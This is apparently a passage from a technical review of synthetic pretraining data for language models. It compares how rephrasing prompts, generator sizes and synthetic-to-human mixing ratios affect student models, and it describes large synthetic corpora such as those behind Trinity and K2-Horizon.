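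A finer search put the best share of Wikipedia-style text at about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and budgets grew. Textbooks often worked best at under 5% in small runs and at higher shares in larger ones. The search tested no share between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate. It is close to the 37% at which accuracy peaked in Chen and colleagues' study.

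The human-written baseline in these experiments was unfiltered web text, much of it poorly written. Part of the advantage of rephrasing may therefore come from cleaning up bad pages, and filtering them out might achieve some of the same gain. Adding synthetic text lowered the loss even though the web pages had a wider vocabulary and word frequencies closer to those of the test collections, so variety of vocabulary did not explain the results.

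One experiment compared generator sizes by having Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages. Student models trained on the 8-billion model's text did better than those trained on the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's questions and answers were no more useful than the 8-billion model's, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently less useful. The experiment used a single student size, only 5 billion training tokens, and training mixes with at most 20% synthetic text.

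### Prompt design and generator size

Niklaus and colleagues varied the prompt, the generator and the source pages separately. Their standard student model had 1.2 billion parameters. It trained on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. They report an average score over 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths. Repeating a run with different random starting values typically changed the score by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

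The prompt mattered most. With the same small generator and the same source pages, scores ranged from 11.8 for extracting knowledge into textbook-like passages to 15.3 for turning pages into maths word problems. Plain paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1. The four formats that the researchers designed themselves did well even without any human-written text in the mix:

| Format | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half FineWeb-HQ |
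|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Students trained only on human-written text scored 11.82 with FineWeb-HQ and 13.77 with DCLM, another filtered web corpus. All four formats thus beat the FineWeb-HQ pages they came from, but only maths problems also beat DCLM without human text in the mix. Whether synthetic text matches human-written text in this comparison therefore depends on which corpus is the baseline.

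The benefit of synthetic text also depends on the test. In the mixed runs, maths problems raised the score on SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage, from DCLM's 42.6 to 53.8. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the score fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Adding human-written pages recovered part of the loss on HellaSwag. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the overall gain may come from training on text that resembles the benchmarks.

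Generator size mattered little above a low minimum. With maths problems from Gemma 3 models, the standard student scored 13.8 when the generator had 270 million parameters, 15.3 when it had 1 billion and 14.8 when it had 27 billion. Larger students, with up to 6.2 billion parameters, also showed no steady gain from larger generators. However, a more complicated prompt, which asks the generator to reason about a draft before improving it, worked better with a generator of 4 billion parameters.

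Both studies found that very large generators bring no further benefit for rephrasing, but the minimum adequate size was nearer 1 billion parameters in one and 8 billion in the other. The small advantage that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4o doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Their generators received only a topic and keywords and had to supply the facts, whereas a rephrasing model is given the facts in the source text.

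Studies disagree more clearly about the best mixing ratio. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, the average benchmark score rose from 15.1 at 10% to 15.8 at 30% and about 16.8 between 60% and 80%, and was still 16.7 at 90%. Different measures probably explain much of the difference from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which used loss on ordinary prose. That loss measures how well a model predicts human writing, while many of the benchmarks test how well it answers questions.

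The studies also differ on whether synthetic text helps larger students less. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* fitted curves which suggest that synthetic text becomes less useful as models grow, and Qin and colleagues expected paraphrases to become ineffective at 7 billion parameters. But when Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of FineWeb-HQ with tables, a student with 0.5 billion parameters gained 4.7 points and one with 6.2 billion gained 5.2. All their students trained on the same 21 billion tokens, so the largest had relatively little text for its size.

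Niklaus and colleagues argue that variety in the generated text matters more than following the requested format exactly. They asked six generators of about the same size for maths problems and counted the different openings (the first ten characters) in 10,000 texts. The last column gives the student's average score across all four formats.

| Generator | Different openings | Correct equations | Student's score |
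|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 57.3% | 16.55 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 68.1% | 14.72 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 61.8% | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 71.6% | 14.79 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 71.1% | 15.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 78.9% | 14.49 |

The generators with the best and worst students fit the argument. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its texts in the same way and produced the weakest student, despite having the most accurate arithmetic. SmolLM2 produced the best student, although 23% of its "maths problems" contained no digits. The generators in between fit less well. Gemma 3 used almost as many different openings as SmolLM2, but its student did little better than Qwen 3's, while Falcon 3 used few and its student came second. Across the researchers' experiments, the correlation between consistent formatting and student performance was only −0.29. They also point out that SmolLM2 had been trained on rewriting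 tasks, which may explain much of its lead.

### Why rephrasing preserves variety

A generator that receives the same prompt every time has to produce all the variety itself. A generator that rewrites a different page each time gets some of it from the people who wrote the pages. Let X be the source page and Y the generated text. In terms of the effective numbers that diversity measures use,

exp(H(Y)) = exp(I(X; Y)) × exp(H(Y|X))

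Here H(Y) is the entropy of the generated text, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the source is known. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much information the text contains about its source. With a fixed prompt, I(X; Y) is zero, and the corpus is only as varied as the generator's responses to that prompt.

Suppose a developer draws pages from a pool of one million, and the generator always rewrites a given page the same way, so H(Y|X) is zero. If each rewrite keeps enough detail to identify its page, the corpus has an effective number of one million texts. If the generator drops so much detail that each group of ten pages gets the same rewrite, the effective number falls to 100,000.

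Topics work in the same way but contribute less. Chen and colleagues' 300,000 topics varied the subject, but GPT-4o still supplied the facts, examples and arguments, with the same tendencies across all 20 passages on a topic. A web page supplies these details as well as the subject, which may be why rephrased pages did better than textbooks in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, Cosmopedia, which they describe as written from scratch, scored 10.3 on its own, lower than any of their four rephrased formats. Neither comparison isolates the effect of variety, because the texts also differ in style, accuracy and generator.

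Rephrasing preserves variety of content better than variety of form. The 7,619 texts that Qwen 3 began identically were rewrites of web pages, not answers to one repeated request. Rewriting the same page again adds only the generator's own variation, which is one reason each further paraphrase is less useful. The rewritten corpus can also be no broader than its sources. If a developer rewrites only pages that a classifier rates as educational, the synthetic text will also lack the kinds of writing that the classifier rejects.

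### Corpora of several trillion tokens

Current synthetic pretraining data relies heavily on human sources. For the Trinity models, Sirovatka and colleagues report about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. A partner company, DatologyAI, selected high-quality pages, then used models to turn them into questions and answers, change their style or reorganise them to be denser and easier to read. The 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion, so its training may not have included all of the synthetic text.

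The K2 Team went further in combining human sources with varied prompts. Four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* trained on 22 trillion tokens, and about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic. For programming exercises, the team combined 1,304 algorithms and data structures with "diversity knobs", which are settings for difficulty, subject area, style of request and many other attributes. This gave 66 billion possible combinations before adding snippets of real code. Exercises based on the same algorithm shared on average only about 1% of their five-word sequences.

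The low overlap in wording is better evidence of variety than the number of combinations, but two exercises that share no five-word sequence can still have the same solution.

The team's largest synthetic collection uses web pages as sources. A model wrote about 6 million deeper questions based on ones that people had asked online. For each, a search engine found eight relevant documents among 994 million, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote texts that drew on them. The instructions specified one of 58 genres, such as a legal memorandum or a lesson plan, one of 47 ways of reasoning, or a type of planning or data analysis task. This produced 1.1 billion texts with 3.2 trillion tokens, or nearly 190 texts per question. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy peak at far fewer, 20 per topic, but their texts on a topic all came from the same prompt.

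To check its reasoning texts for repetition, the K2 Team built WZIP, a compressor that, unlike gzip, can find long repeated passages that are far apart. The team measured how the compression ratio grew as it added documents. The ratio grows slowly for human-written web text and code, and it followed nearly the same trend for the reasoning texts. An earlier version of these texts, made without search or diversity controls, was clearly more repetitive.

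This comparison includes human-written text as a reference, which many claims about redundancy lack. But compressors don't detect paraphrases, so a corpus could compress about as much as human text and still contain a much narrower range of arguments. The team treats compression as a supplement to checks on meaning and quality.

Other parts of the corpus are less varied. Computer programs generated more than 80% of its 250 million maths problems, and the K2 Team think the variety and quality of these problems could be much better.

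The team left most of their synthetic text unchecked, partly to preserve diversity. They removed only faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as cut-off answers and text that repeats endlessly. SmolLM2 succeeded despite its poor arithmetic, which gives this policy some support, though Niklaus and colleagues' benchmarks mostly tested skills other than calculation.

The K2 Team also found that small trial runs can favour the wrong mix. They compared a mix containing 37% web text and 4% instruction data with one containing 23% and 13%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with more instruction data scored 40.5 on average, and the mix with more web text scored 36.6. For a model of 31 billion parameters, the team predicted that the mix with more web text would score higher, at 57.4 against 55.1, and they chose that mix. The prediction extrapolates to about 340 times as many training tokens as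 the largest trial run used. It doesn't show that larger models need more human writing, because the "web" category includes text that models had rephrased.

The largest K2-Horizon model ranked first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks in a comparison with four other open models. Such results show that developers can build a strong model with trillions of synthetic tokens, but they are not a controlled test against human text, because the other models differ in architecture, computing power and post-training, and may also have been trained on synthetic text. A controlled test would need an otherwise identical model trained on the same number of human-written tokens.

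There may not be enough good human text to train such a twin. Quality classifiers rated only 1.9 trillion of the 6.75 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's own web collection as high or medium-high quality. A twin trained on 22 trillion human-written tokens would have to repeat the best pages many times, use much weaker ones or find other sources, and each choice would give a different baseline.
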